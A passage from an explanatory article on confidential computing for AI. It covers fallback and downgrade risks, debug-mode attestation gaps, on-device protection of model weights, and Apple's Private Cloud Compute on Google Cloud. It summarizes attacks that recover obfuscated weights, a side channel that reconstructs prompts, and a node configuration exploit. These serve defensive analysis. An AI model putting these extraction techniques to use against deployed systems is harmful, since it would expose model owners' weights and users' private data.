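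3. The same pod on the same machine requests the secret again and gets it.

The tutorial attributes the first refusal to a failed verification, but in its log the verifier approved the evidence both times. Only the policy changed, so protecting the secret depends on protecting the account that can edit the policy.

The tutorial then repeats the exercise with an encrypted program. At first the pod fails to start because the key server doesn't have the program's key. Once the developer adds the key, the program should run normally, still without a TEE. In this setup, encryption hides the program from the host only until the key server releases the key.

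The default settings let the host's owner run commands inside the pod, and the tutorial also shows how to block this. On an ordinary machine, the host can still read the pod's memory with the block in place. The host might also remove the block, and without real attestation nobody outside can tell whether it has.

Intel's toolkit for SGX has a simulation mode, in which remote attestation is supposed to fail. At least one developer was puzzled when the sample program for remote attestation reported success in that mode. Intel explains that the sample uses an imitation of the attestation service and never contacts the real one. A different sample that does contact the real service fails in simulation mode. A success message therefore means little unless the user knows which service did the check.

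A build labeled "release" may still use simulation, even though the label suggests a finished product. Intel describes simulation as an overlay that developers can apply to both release and debug builds, although they mostly use it with debug builds.

### Debug modes on real hardware

A debug mode is harder to notice than a simulation because the machine can have the right chip with the feature nominally on. Developers need debug modes because a TEE otherwise hides a program's memory from them while they are trying to fix it.

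Google's Confidential Space has two versions of its system image. According to Google Cloud's *Confidential Space images*, the production version locks out the workload's operator. The debug version allows remote logins and gives the operator root access, which means full control of the virtual machine. Google intends the debug version only for non-production data.

The attestation token records which version is running, but somebody has to check it. NCC Group (2025), a security company that reviewed Confidential Space, found a mistake customers could make when connecting it to Amazon's cloud. If a customer's access rule does not require the word "STABLE" in a particular field, a workload on a debug image could access the customer's Amazon resources. Google documents the field, but NCC Group thought readers might miss its importance and recommended that access rules require it.

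Amazon's Nitro Enclaves are less prone to this mistake. An enclave in debug mode still produces an attestation document, but AWS's *Cryptographic attestation* says that its measurements are all zeros. A key server that requires a particular program's measurement will therefore withhold the key without a separate rule about debugging. Forgetting to check one field is not enough to defeat this protection, but a customer who checks no measurements could still send the key to an enclave in debug mode.

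### A fleet with 100 unprotected machines

A large service may have both kinds of machine. Suppose a provider has 900 protected machines and 100 unprotected ones, all equally fast, and the hospital sends 20 records.

If the hospital's software doesn't check attestations and the provider sends each request to a random machine, every record has a 90% chance of reaching a protected one. The chance that at least one of the 20 is exposed is:

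1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88, or 88%

On average, two of the 20 records reach an unprotected machine. If the provider instead keeps all 20 requests on one randomly chosen machine, the average is the same, but there is a 10% chance that all 20 are exposed and a 90% chance that none are.

These figures assume that the provider is not trying to read the records. A hostile provider can send the hospital's requests straight to an unprotected machine, so the chance of exposure is 100%. Upgrading most of the remaining machines helps against bad luck but does not stop a hostile provider:

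| Unprotected machines out of 1,000 | Chance of exposure in 20 requests, random routing | Chance if a hostile operator chooses the route |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 88% | 100% |
| 10 | 18% | 100% |
| 1 | 2% | 100% |

Now suppose the hospital's software checks the attestation before each request and encrypts the record so that only the attested machine can read it. No records are exposed, provided the hardware works and nobody can fake the feature. If every customer does this, the service can't use 100 machines, a tenth of its capacity.

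The lost capacity may go unnoticed for much of the day. When demand is enough to fill 800 machines, the 900 protected machines can handle it at 89% capacity. If demand rises enough to fill 950 machines, about 5% of requests have to wait or fail. The provider can still use the other 100 machines for customers who have agreed to go without the protection.

The weights are at greater risk than the prompts, because every machine that serves the model has a copy. If the key server releases the key to all 1,000 machines, a hostile host can take the weights from any of the 100 unprotected ones, however prompts are routed. A guarantee against a hostile operator is therefore only as strong as the weakest machine that the client or the model owner's key server accepts.

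### How an attacker can exploit a fallback

In a downgrade attack, the attacker gets a client to accept weaker protection than it could have had. The attacker does not need to break a TEE if the client will work without one.

Suppose the hospital's software uses an ordinary machine only when no protected machine responds. A TEE does not prevent the provider from switching off its protected machines or blocking the connection to them. The software would then send the record to an ordinary machine, where the provider could read it. If the software failed closed instead, the provider would cause an outage but learn nothing from the record. An outsider who had taken over the provider's routing system and an unprotected machine could also exploit the fallback to read the record.

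A warning helps only if someone acts on it before the record leaves the hospital. If the hospital receives a message that protected machines are busy, it cannot easily tell whether this is true, because a real shortage and an attack look the same from outside. Staff who frequently see the message may also learn to click through it.

The hospital's software therefore has to make the decision itself. If it relies on the provider's gateway to check the attestation, a hostile provider can report that an unprotected machine passed.

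### Should a service ever fall back?

Confidential Containers says it provides the test runtime so that the many developers without a TEE machine can still contribute. These developers can test with invented secrets, though, instead of real ones. NVIDIA FLARE's *HashiCorp Vault and Trustee KBS Joint Deployment Guide*, which covers NVIDIA's software for training a model across several organisations, allows the test attester for development but requires real TEE hardware for clients in production. This separation works as long as the production key server rejects test evidence.

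A hospital may also have no confidential machines available in its region. If the service runs only on such machines, the hospital can't use it. The hospital can reasonably choose to use an ordinary machine and accept the risk, but it should do so knowingly and under a contract that describes the ordinary service. A provider that makes this choice for the hospital while still advertising that it cannot read prompts has misled the hospital.

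Uptime is a harder case. A doctor in an emergency department may urgently need a summary of a patient's record, and a working machine can fail attestation because of a mismatched firmware record. Delay could harm the patient, while the chance that an administrator is reading patient records at that moment may be small. But the software can try another protected machine first, and the provider can keep some in reserve. If all of them fail, the doctor can still read the patient's record directly.

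The hospital could also decide in advance which requests may fall back to an ordinary service. An attacker can trigger the fallback at will, so the hospital should allow it only for data it would be willing to send to such a service every day. That may include emergency records if the hospital judges a delay to be worse than exposure, but then it should not describe those records as protected from the provider.

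Providers can also cite cost as a reason to use ordinary machines at busy times, given the losses that Asad and Grunseid measured with standard serving software. That argument is much weaker for a provider willing to tune its software. Some programs also need features that confidential mode disables. The provider can run those programs on ordinary machines and sell them as a separate product.

Falling back to unprotected machines is hardest to justify when a model's weights are on another company's hardware. A short outage costs the model owner some revenue, which it can recover when the protected machines return. If the owner's key server releases the key to an unprotected machine to avoid the outage, the host can keep a copy of the model permanently.

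## What changes on phones, personal computers and edge devices?

Suppose the hospital's doctors start summarising records with a small language model that runs on their own tablets. The records no longer go to a data centre, so no cloud administrator can read them. But the model's weights are now on a machine that the model owner doesn't control, and whoever holds the tablet can attack it for as long as they like.

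The owner of a device may be the person its security protects or a potential attacker. A phone that locks away its owner's fingerprint protects the owner from thieves and malicious apps, but when it hides a model's weights, the owner may be the one trying to extract them. Many developers do little to prevent this. *TZ-LLM* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier study which found that most mobile apps left their models completely unprotected, while the others encrypted the files but still exposed the weights in memory.

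A cloud company can also buy thousands of identical servers, whereas an app has to run on whatever its customers own.

### What the protected areas can hold

Arm added TrustZone to its processors in 2004 (Pinto and Santos, 2019, *Demystifying Arm TrustZone*). TrustZone divides the processor into a normal world, which runs Android or another full operating system, and a secure world, which runs a minimal operating system and a few trusted programs. One controller keeps the normal world out of up to eight blocks of memory, and another decides which world can use each device. The secure world usually holds small programs that protect secrets. For example, the program that handles Android's keys runs in a secure context, most often TrustZone, according to the Android Open Source Project. TrustZone does not encrypt memory, so it offers little protection against an owner who taps the memory chips.

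Apple builds a separate processor, the Secure Enclave, into its main chip. Apple's *The Secure Enclave* lists it in every iPhone since the 5s and every Mac with Apple's own processors. It holds encryption keys, the data for checking passcodes, and face and fingerprint data. It encrypts its share of memory with a new key at each start-up, and if it detects tampering there, it stops accepting requests until the device restarts. Apple runs it at a low clock speed to help resist attacks on its power supply and clock, so it is poorly suited to running a language model. Since the A14 and M1 chips, the Secure Enclave has also been able to use the main neural engine, Apple's AI accelerator, in a secure mode. Apple's chips can therefore share an accelerator between protected and ordinary work, but Apple describes this only for biometric data.

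On Windows, an application can move sensitive data and code, such as the code that decrypts private data, into a virtualization-based security (VBS) enclave. Microsoft calls this a "software-based trusted execution environment". The Windows hypervisor isolates the enclave from the rest of the application and from the Windows kernel. Microsoft says the enclave needs no special hardware, although its *Virtualization-based Security (VBS)* says the hypervisor relies on the processor's virtualization features. The enclave is better suited to protecting a user from malware than to protecting a model owner from the user, because it depends on Windows software running on the user's own machine.

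### Windows Recall sets a minimum

Recall is a Windows feature that regularly saves pictures of the screen, called snapshots, so the user can search for something they saw earlier. On a doctor's PC, the snapshots could include patient records. Microsoft's *Update on Recall security and privacy architecture* (2024) explains that Recall is off unless the user turns it on, and that it always encrypts the snapshots. The PC's trusted platform module protects the encryption keys, and only code in a VBS enclave can use them.

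Microsoft's *Retrace your steps with Recall* sets these minimum requirements:

- a Copilot+ PC, Microsoft's label for PCs built to run AI, that meets its Secured-core security standard
- a neural processing unit (NPU, an accelerator for AI) capable of 40 trillion operations per second
- 16 GB of memory, eight logical processors and 256 GB of storage
- disk encryption, turned on
- Windows Hello Enhanced Sign-in Security, with a fingerprint or other biometric sign-in

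Recall's NPU, memory and processor requirements are for performance, while its Secured-core, disk encryption and sign-in requirements are for security. Buyers don't need to check the Secured-core standard separately, since Microsoft's *What is Recall (preview)?* says all Copilot+ PCs meet it.

Recall is unavailable on PCs that don't meet its requirements, rather than running with weaker protection. Microsoft can do this because Recall is an optional feature on recent machines. The software enclave also lets Microsoft use one design on processors from several makers. Pureinfotech's *Windows Recall* reports that the feature became fully available with the May 2025 security update on PCs with Qualcomm, AMD and Intel chips.

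### Android labels each key

Android phones come from many manufacturers and their hardware varies widely, so an app can ask for a signed statement about where the phone keeps a particular key. The Android Open Source Project's *Key and ID attestation* defines three labels for that location.

| Label | Where the phone protects the key | Strengths and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Software | In the ordinary Android system | No hardware barrier |
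| TrustedEnvironment | In an isolated part of the main processor, usually TrustZone | Fast, but shares a processor with Android |
| StrongBox | In a separate secure processor | Harder to extract keys from, but slower and able to do less at once |

The comparison in the last two rows follows Guardsquare (2026), a mobile security company. The company suggests using the separate processor only for extremely sensitive keys, such as those that protect financial transactions.

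Google's *Verify hardware-backed key pairs with key attestation* tells developers to check that the attestation's certificates lead back to Google's root key and that its security level is TrustedEnvironment or StrongBox. A hospital could refuse to store records on tablets whose security level is "Software".

Even a key labelled as hardware-backed may have some rules that only software enforces, such as when an app may use it. The key's attestation lists these separately from the rules that hardware enforces. According to comments in the e Foundation's copy of Android's source code, an attacker who takes over the kernel can defeat some of the software-enforced rules.

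On an iPhone, an outsider gets less proof even though the hardware may be just as good. Apple offers no way for another company's app to prove that its key is in the Secure Enclave, according to the documentation of Blerify, whose software checks digital wallets. The wallet app can only report that the key is there, and the hospital has to trust that report.

Android's labels also describe only the key. A StrongBox key can protect a model's weights in storage, but the device's owner may still be able to copy the decrypted weights from memory unless the app runs the model inside a TEE.

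### Signed photographs carry an assurance level

C2PA is a technical standard for attaching a signed record of origin and edits to a photo or other file. The record can help people tell a camera's photo from an AI-generated image. The device's owner is again a possible attacker, because an owner who extracts the camera's signing key can sign a fake.

The Content Authenticity Initiative's *C2PA conformance program* describes two assurance levels for products that sign files, with level 2 the higher. Applicants must document how their product generates and stores keys and how it resists abuse. C2PA then sets a maximum level for the product based on its overall design. Each copy of the product signs files with a certificate that states that copy's level, which may be lower than the maximum. The same camera app could therefore sign at level 2 on one phone and level 1 on another.

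An older C2PA specification shows how hardware can support the signature. The device's root of trust signs a hash of the photo's record together with measurements of the app and the system it runs on. The recipient can then check the software as well as the key. But even a perfectly secure camera will sign a photo of a fake picture on a screen.

The person who receives the photo has to decide whether level 1 is good enough, much as an Android app's developer chooses which labels to accept. Microsoft has already made this choice for Recall's users.

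### Why a whole language model rarely fits

A key is a few dozen bytes long, but a language model can take up several gigabytes. *TZ-LLM* reports that Llama-3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, needs 8.4 GB of memory to run, including 8 GB for its weights when they are stored as 8-bit numbers. Ordinary smartphones have at most 24 GB in total. Phones usually set aside TrustZone's memory when they start up, so reserving enough for this model would leave other apps short of memory even when the model wasn't in use.

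The phone could instead claim the memory when the user asks a question, but in the tests this added 11.6 seconds before the model could begin processing the prompt. TrustZone needs large unbroken blocks of memory, so the phone first has to move other data out of the way, which took up to 4.2 seconds. The phone also has to start the program, read the weights from storage and decrypt them.

Lack of access to the NPU is a bigger obstacle. Phones usually assign it to the normal world, where camera and photo apps use it, so a model inside TrustZone has to run on the main processor. On the test board, that processor took 164 seconds to read a 512-token prompt. The NPU was 12.5 times as fast, so it would take about 13 seconds. *LoRO* (Xiong, 2025) reports that inference took 112 times as long when it ran wholly inside a TEE.

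TZ-LLM shows that a whole model can sometimes fit in the secure world. It loads the weights in the order they are used and starts computing while later weights are still loading. It leaves most of the NPU's driver, some 60,000 lines of code with its dependencies, in the normal world and adds a driver of about 1,000 lines to the secure world, which can then take over the NPU for each protected job and return it afterwards. Compared with running the model unprotected, the first token took 5.2 to 28.3% longer on average, and later tokens were 1.3 to 4.9% slower.

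TZ-LLM's results come from a development board on which the researchers could change both the secure and the normal operating system. An app developer generally can't do that on a commercial phone, because the manufacturer controls the secure world. For now, the results show what a phone manufacturer could build more than what an app can rely on. The design also doesn't defend against physical attacks on memory, which matter more when the attacker owns the device.

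A desktop computer with a confidential GPU would avoid most of these problems, but the DGX Spark, NVIDIA's small desktop for AI work, doesn't support confidential computing, according to the forum thread *Confidential computing support for DGX Spark / GB10*. If the hospital runs a licensed model on a DGX Spark, the model owner gets none of the protection that a B200 server could have provided, even though both machines have Blackwell GPUs.

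### Running part of the model inside the TEE

A developer can split a model between a secure TEE and a faster but unprotected accelerator. Early systems ran the most sensitive layers inside the TEE and left the rest readable outside it. *Game of Arrows* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) notes that later work showed this approach to be vulnerable, even when the exposed weights had seemed unimportant.

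Newer systems disguise the weights they send outside. Multiplying by the weights accounts for about 66% of a language model's arithmetic, so this is the work most worth moving to the accelerator:

1. Before the model runs, its owner scrambles each table of weights and keeps the instructions for unscrambling the results inside the TEE.
2. For each layer, the TEE masks the input with random numbers and sends it to the GPU.
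3. The GPU multiplies the masked input by the scrambled weights.
4. The TEE removes the mask and corrects for the scrambling, then does the small calculations that remain before the next layer.

Undoing the scrambling has to take much less computation than the multiplication, or the TEE might as well do the multiplication itself. Most systems therefore just shuffle the columns of each table and multiply them by secret numbers.

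*Game of Arrows* shows why this fails. A column of weights is a list of numbers that can be pictured as an arrow. Shuffling the arrows or changing their lengths doesn't change their directions. Most companies start from a public model and adjust it with their own data (fine-tuning), which barely changes the directions either. The paper's attack, ArrowMatch, compares each scrambled column with the columns of the public model and pairs up those that point the same way. It then corrects the lengths using a small amount of data from queries to the protected model.

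The researchers tested ArrowMatch against five published defences. On CIFAR-100, a standard image-recognition test, the original model, ViT-Base, scored about 93%. An attacker who could only query the model built a copy that scored 44%. Copies built with ArrowMatch scored 87 to 90%, depending on the defence, so the defences gave very little protection.

### A defence, and the attack that broke it

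The same paper proposed a stronger defence called ArrowCloak. It adds a different multiple of one secret arrow, *v*, to every column before shuffling:

scrambled column = *p* × original column + *q* × *v*

The numbers *p* and *q* are secret and differ from column to column. Each column now points in a new direction, so ArrowMatch can't find its partner. ArrowMatch's copy of the image model scored only 55%, much closer to the 44% of an attacker with no access to the weights. The TEE can also undo the change with little computation. On a PC with Intel's SGX, the 1.5-billion-parameter model GPT2-XL took 6.4 seconds per input with ArrowCloak and 23.3 seconds when run entirely inside the TEE.

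In August 2026, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure*, broke ArrowCloak with an attack called ArrowRevelio. It exploits the fact that every column contains some of the same *v*:

1. The attacker looks for the direction along which the scrambled columns vary most, using a standard technique called singular value decomposition. This direction is almost exactly that of *v*.
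2. The attacker removes that direction from both the scrambled columns and the public model's columns.
3. What remains of each scrambled column points almost the same way as its public counterpart, so the attacker can match them up.
4. For each pair, the attacker estimates *p* and the amount of *v* that the defence added, and then reverses the formula.

ArrowRevelio matched at least 99.92% of the columns in each of six tests. It needed no queries to the protected model and no access to the TEE. The recovered classification models worked nearly as well as the originals:

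| Model | Task | Original accuracy | Recovered accuracy | Same answer as the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | Recognising images (CIFAR-100) | 92.37% | 90.78% | 94.39% |
| BERT-base | Judging sentiment (SST-2) | 91.63% | 91.86% | 99.54% |
| GPT-2 | Judging sentiment (SST-2) | 90.83% | 91.06% | 97.94% |

ArrowCloak's designers argued that undoing the scrambling meant solving learning with errors, a problem that cryptographers believe to be hard. Liu and colleagues point out that to prove ArrowCloak hard to break, the designers needed to show that anyone who could break it could also solve learning with errors. They instead rewrote their own problem to resemble learning with errors, which doesn't prove that it is hard, because an easy problem can be rewritten that way too.

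Using many secret arrows instead of one weakens the attack, but it also gives the TEE more arithmetic to do. On BERT-base, the recovered model gave the same answer as the original 95.53% of the time with 64 arrows, 74.43% with 256 and 48.05% with 512. The last figure is about what coin-flipping would achieve on a task with two possible answers. With 512 arrows, however, the TEE was doing roughly as much arithmetic as if it had run all the protected multiplications itself, which defeats the purpose of using the accelerator.

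In ArrowRevelio's main tests, the attacker has the exact public model from which the owner started, so a model trained from scratch would not be exposed in the same way. The tested models are also much smaller than Llama-3-8B, but size alone probably won't protect larger models. The attack took 11.5 seconds on BERT-base, whose smaller weight tables have 768 columns. By the paper's running-time formula, it would take roughly half an hour on the same number of tables with dimensions about five times as large, as in an 8-billion-parameter model.

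Researchers are still proposing replacements. Xiong reports that LoRO makes inference take only 1.49 times as long and resists theft much better than earlier schemes. But LoRO also builds its disguise from a small number of shared components. This is the kind of pattern that ArrowRevelio exploits in ArrowCloak, so LoRO needs testing against a similar attack. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (2026) presents a general attack on this family of defences and adds two new kinds of scrambling to resist it. In *SLIM*, Wang, Guan and colleagues say that existing schemes trade security against speed, and they offer their own system as a way to avoid this trade-off.

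Given this record, a model owner should expect partial shielding only to delay a thief, since an attacker can save the scrambled weights today and try again when someone publishes a better attack. Owners should not put weights on a customer's device if their theft would be a disaster.

### How Intel withdrew a guarantee from PCs

*Game of Arrows* measured ArrowCloak's speed on an Intel Core i7-8700, an older PC processor with SGX. A developer could not repeat that test on a recent Intel consumer chip, because Intel dropped SGX from its consumer line in 2021 and lists it as deprecated for 11th and 12th generation Core processors. Intel kept developing SGX for its Xeon server chips.

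The best-known loss was Ultra HD Blu-ray playback on PCs. Licensed playback programs such as PowerDVD relied on SGX to protect the film from copying by the disc's owner, the person most able to copy it. When Intel dropped SGX from its new processors, these programs failed closed, refusing to play the discs on them. This protected the film studios, but customers who bought newer computers lost a feature their old ones had.

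Ultra HD Blu-ray discs stopped playing on new PCs because Intel had left SGX out of the processors, not because of the serious flaws researchers had found in it. An AI company that had used SGX to protect a model on customers' PCs would have faced the same choice as the makers of the disc-playing software: not support the new machines, or run the model on them without the protection.

Microsoft has since narrowed support for its software enclaves too, listing VBS enclaves as deprecated on Windows 11 version 23H2 and earlier as of April 2025. Developers now need a newer version of Windows 11, or Windows Server 2025. A customer who loses a VBS enclave this way may be able to get it back by updating Windows, but no update can add SGX to a processor made without it.

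## Can one service keep the same guarantee on different hardware?

When Intel dropped SGX, disc-playing software stopped working on new PCs because nothing in them could do SGX's job. In June 2026 Apple added a new kind of hardware to its Private Cloud Compute (PCC) and said the service's guarantee would stay the same. PCC handles requests to Apple Intelligence, the company's AI features, that are too demanding for an iPhone, iPad or Mac. Apple introduced it in 2024 on servers built around its own chips, and promised that nobody except the user, not even Apple, could read the data. PCC now also runs on machines in Google's data centres, with Intel processors, NVIDIA GPUs and Google's Titan security chip.

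According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, the company built its latest models with the technology behind Google's Gemini, and the hardest tasks, such as complex reasoning, run on Google Cloud. Jonathan Sandhu, a systems architect quoted in InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time*, calls the design "the engineering solution to a business dependency problem". Apple still runs its own servers in parallel, so if a doctor asks Siri on her iPhone about a long email from a patient, her request could go to Apple's servers or to Google Cloud.

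Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, published in June 2024, sets five requirements for the service. Apple says these requirements are unchanged on the rented machines, although different parts now enforce them.

### Stateless computation

PCC may use the doctor's data only to answer her request, and it must keep no trace of the data afterwards, even in logs.

On Apple silicon, the program that runs the model deletes the request when it finishes. PCC also regularly recycles the memory areas that handled requests, in case any data remains. The Secure Enclave generates a new random key for the server's data volume at every restart and never saves the old one, so anything written there by mistake becomes unreadable after a restart.

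On Google Cloud, Apple replaces the shared inference software after a short time, and a separate process reads each request first. Both measures are software, so they are easy to move between machines. In its June announcement, Apple does not name a replacement for the Secure Enclave's disposable key.

The requirement has also loosened a little. In July 2026, ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' published policies, recorded a new entry in the contents list of Apple's PCC security guide. The entry describes an agent that holds conversations "with bounded cross-request state", so some information from one request can survive until the next, within limits.

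### Enforceable guarantees

Apple's Private Cloud Compute (PCC) must enforce every guarantee through technology, without relying on outside components. In an ordinary cloud service, the load balancer often decrypts requests before distributing them, and an engineer investigating a fault could log thousands of them.

The doctor's iPhone instead encrypts her request with the public keys of particular PCC servers, which Apple calls nodes. The load balancer never has the matching private keys. On Apple silicon, a node runs only code that appears on a list Apple has signed for that node. The Secure Enclave loads the list, and nobody can add to it while the node is running. The Secure Enclave also protects the node's private keys from copying.

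On Google Cloud, Intel TDX isolates the virtual machine from the host, and NVIDIA's confidential computing mode extends that protection to the GPU. *Titanium hardware security architecture at Google* describes how the Titan chip sits between the rest of the server and the flash memory that holds its start-up code. Apple devices still accept only software that Apple has approved.

Apple keeps the private keys in a separate confidential virtual machine, isolated from outside input. The software that handles requests runs in another virtual machine and has to process whatever users send, so a malicious request might exploit a bug in it. An attacker who broke in that way could read the data in that machine but would not find the keys there. The key machine therefore does part of the Secure Enclave's job. However, the Secure Enclave is a separate processor, while the key machine depends on the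 same kind of isolation as the machine that handles requests.

### No privileged runtime access

Apple's staff must not be able to bypass the protections, even during an outage. On Apple silicon, Apple left remote logins and debugging tools out of the nodes' software. The nodes also have no general logging, and only fields that Apple has specified and reviewed in advance can leave the nodes.

On the rented machines, the service must also guard against Google's administrators, who control the host. TDX stops them from reading the virtual machine's memory, but they may still be able to watch how the virtual machine uses it. *OTRO* describes an attack on TDX in which hostile host software recorded which memory addresses a program used as it split a prompt into tokens. Without decrypting anything, the attackers reconstructed prompts with more than 90% similarity to the original text.

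Apple says it does not "rely solely on confidential computing technologies" against such attacks. It also treats the host's software as part of the trusted computing base and extends the ban on privileged access to that software. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) write in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* that Apple and Google developed open-source host software for this purpose. Converge Digest's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute Beyond Apple Data Centers* (2026) reports that attestation covers both the host and the virtual machine.

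This reverses a usual selling point of confidential virtual machines, that the customer can ignore the host. Apple therefore has more code to check. But an administrator would have to change the host's software to install a program that watches memory, and attestation should reveal the change.

### Non-targetability

An attacker must not be able to target a particular user without attacking the whole system. Apple assumes that a skilled attacker with physical access might break into a few nodes, so it tries to stop that attacker from steering the doctor's requests to those nodes.

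Three measures hide who she is:

- Her request carries a single-use credential based on blind signatures. Apple signs the credential without seeing it, so Apple can later recognise it as valid but cannot tell whom it was issued to.
- A relay run by another company hides her internet address.
- The load balancer sees only what it needs to choose a model, with nothing that identifies her or her phone.

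The phone also encrypts each request for only a small group of nodes. Suppose PCC had 1,000 nodes and the phone encrypted each request for 10 of them. An attacker who controlled one node could decrypt about 1% of requests. If the doctor sent 20 requests, the attacker would have an 18% chance of being able to decrypt at least one, the same as in the earlier example of random routing with 10 unprotected machines out of 1,000. In that example, a hostile operator could raise the chance to 100% by choosing the route. PCC's load balancer has no information about which requests are the doctor's, so it cannot single them out.

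This routing design is mostly software, and Apple says the requirement applies in full on Google Cloud. The physical safeguards are harder to transfer. For its own servers, Apple photographs the components at high resolution during manufacture, seals each server with a tamper switch, and inspects it again in the data centre while an outside observer watches. For the servers it rents, Apple instead describes a ledger of machines.

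### Verifiable transparency

Outside researchers must be able to confirm the other four requirements, and to confirm that the software they examined is the software in use.

Apple publishes the measurements of all PCC code in an append-only log, from which nobody can remove an entry undetected. An iPhone encrypts data only for nodes whose attested measurements appear in the log. Apple publishes the programs within 90 days of logging them, or when the relevant update comes out, whichever is sooner. A phone may therefore accept a new release up to 90 days before outsiders can inspect it, but Apple could not later hide that the release existed.

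Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes a research environment in which anyone with a suitable Mac can download a release, start it in a virtual machine and run test requests. Apple has also published the source code of some components and pays up to $1 million for reports of the most serious flaws.

Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) shows this arrangement working. Using the research environment, a Sentry researcher found that the program that sets up a node unpacked a downloaded archive without checking its file names. An attacker who could supply the node's configuration could write files with full privileges during start-up. The researcher used this flaw to redirect the node's operational data to his own server, and Apple paid $150,000. Attestation would not have caught the flaw, because it was in code Apple had approved.

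For Google Cloud, Apple promised to publish all binaries, provide public research tools, and give selected researchers access to live nodes in a research mode.

### The ledger of rented machines

Attestation does not show where a machine is or whether someone has wired equipment to its memory. To guard against tampering in the supply chain, Apple keeps an append-only ledger of all the Google Cloud hardware in the PCC fleet. A machine missing from the ledger should not be able to join the fleet, even if it passes attestation.

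Google offers its other customers a simpler check. Flashbots, a blockchain research company, explains that each Intel host has a unique identifier in its certificate, and that Google runs a public registry where anyone can look it up. Google's *TDX CVM attestation and provenance* shows customers how to verify the host this way. The registry can confirm that a machine belongs to Google, but Apple also needs to know that the machine is part of PCC.

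The ledger would not reveal tampering that happened after Apple listed a machine. Apple calls the ledger "cryptographically verifiable" but does not say in its announcement whether the public can inspect it. If only Apple can, the ledger protects Apple from its suppliers and gives the doctor another reason to trust Apple, but nothing she can check herself.

### Two independent roots of trust

For any component that an attacker could use to extract user data, Apple requires evidence from at least two roots of trust made by independent companies. Someone who stole a signing key from an Intel chip could forge Intel's evidence about a server, but they would still need matching evidence from another company's chip, such as Google's Titan.

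The rule addresses an objection to PCC's original design. *OpenPcc* (2026), which proposes a similar service on widely available hardware, calls Apple's guarantees questionable because "the operator and the root of trust are essentially the same party". On Apple silicon, Apple makes the chip, certifies its keys and runs the server, so it would not need another company's help to forge an attestation. On Google Cloud, other companies hold the hardware keys. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *Confidential Computing Summit 2026* (2026) says that this split reduces the need to trust even the hardware supplier.

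InfoQ reasonably concludes that compromising Intel, NVIDIA or Google alone is not enough to break the chain of verification, but the rule covers only evidence about software. If TDX fails to keep the host out of memory, data can leak even when both companies' reports are accurate. In August 2026 or later, Google Cloud announced that it was addressing a vulnerability in TDX's firmware, which Apple's own servers don't have.

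### Were the protections complete by late 2026?

Apple's June announcement said that PCC on Google Cloud would be "gradually ramping towards the complete set of protections" during the summer preview, but it did not list which protections were missing at the start.

Christoffel (2026), in *Apple adds new popup for AI features that send data to Google*, reported on 6 July that the change had already reached some apps on iOS 26, then the released version of the iPhone's system. Data was therefore going to Google from some ordinary users as well as from people testing the next version.

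It is unclear whether Apple had finished the security work by December 2026. After iOS 27 came out, SlashGear's *How Much Of Your Personal Data Can iOS 27's New Siri Actually* reported that the new Siri still had a beta label and a waiting list. That does not show whether the security work was done, because Apple could have finished it while Siri was still in beta.

Apple also promised to update the security guide later in 2026. ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026) dates one revision to 7 July and another to 14 August. The July contents list has no topic named after Google Cloud, TDX, Titan or NVIDIA. According to ConductAtlas' *Apple Private Cloud Compute Security Guide*, the August version was still current on 21 October. Apple had therefore probably not published the promised account of the rented machines by then, although ConductAtlas monitors the contents page and could miss a change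 inside a chapter.

### What a user could check in the meantime

Christoffel reports that iOS 26 and iOS 27 ask for permission before sending data to Google Cloud, so the doctor can refuse. She can also open Apple Intelligence Report in her privacy settings and export a record of the requests her phone sent to PCC. Neither the permission prompt nor the record shows which protections were working when Google's machine received her request.

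In a June 2026 post on Apple's forum, *Private Cloud Compute trust model across multiple cloud vendors*, a developer asked how users could verify where PCC had processed a given request, and whether apps for regulated organisations could keep requests in a particular region. A hospital would need both answers before letting doctors use the service for patient records.

The phone automatically checks attestation and refuses software that Apple has not approved. But Apple could approve a version that lacks some of the planned protections, and the phone would accept it.

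Ernst & Young audited Apple's controls over the system that prepares PCC nodes (Apple, 2026), but the audit covers only May 2025 to April 2026, before Apple announced the move to Google Cloud.

### Google's Private AI Compute

Google runs a similar service for its own AI features on its own TPU accelerators. In *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025), Google also promises that the user's data is hidden from everyone else, "including Google". The service shares much of PCC's software design: relays run by other companies hide users' addresses, anonymous tokens replace their identities, and staff cannot log in to the servers.

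The hardware protection is uneven. The parts of the service that run on ordinary processors use AMD's TEE. The models run on a TPU platform that Google calls hardened and describes as having security "comparable to a typical TEE".

The larger difference from PCC is who checks the evidence. The user's device verifies the first server it contacts, and that server relies on Google's systems to verify the others. Google compares their attestations with internal reference values and gives a secret key to the servers that pass. PCC nodes also verify one another on the user's behalf, but Apple's reference values are in a public log.

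Google publishes digests (hashes) of the service's application programs, but these do not show what the programs do. As of November 2025, outsiders had to rely on NCC Group's audit to learn that. Google planned to let experts inspect the attestation evidence and to extend its bug-bounty scheme to the service.

| What outsiders can use | PCC on Apple silicon | PCC on Google Cloud, as announced in June 2026 | Private AI Compute, as of November 2025 |
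|---|---|---|---|
| Programs to inspect | Published within 90 days | Promised | Open to auditors; digests public |
| Values for checking attestation | Public log | Same requirement as on Apple silicon | Internal to Google |
| Research tools | Test environment for a Mac | Promised, with access to live nodes | Outside inspection planned |
| Record on the user's device | Exportable report | Exportable report and permission prompt | Network log on Pixel phones |

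Google's design is also moving away from statelessness. According to the 2025 paper, the system discards user data at the end of a session. In *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users*, Pogorelec (2026) reports that Google now plans to store memories on its servers so that an assistant can continue from one device to another. Once a service keeps data, a later break-in can expose old conversations as well as the current one, so users will need to know who can unlock the stored copy.

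### Meta's Private Processing

Meta's Private Processing runs AI features for WhatsApp, such as message summaries, on paired processor and GPU TEEs. According to *OTRO*, it aims to hide messages from both the cloud provider and Meta.

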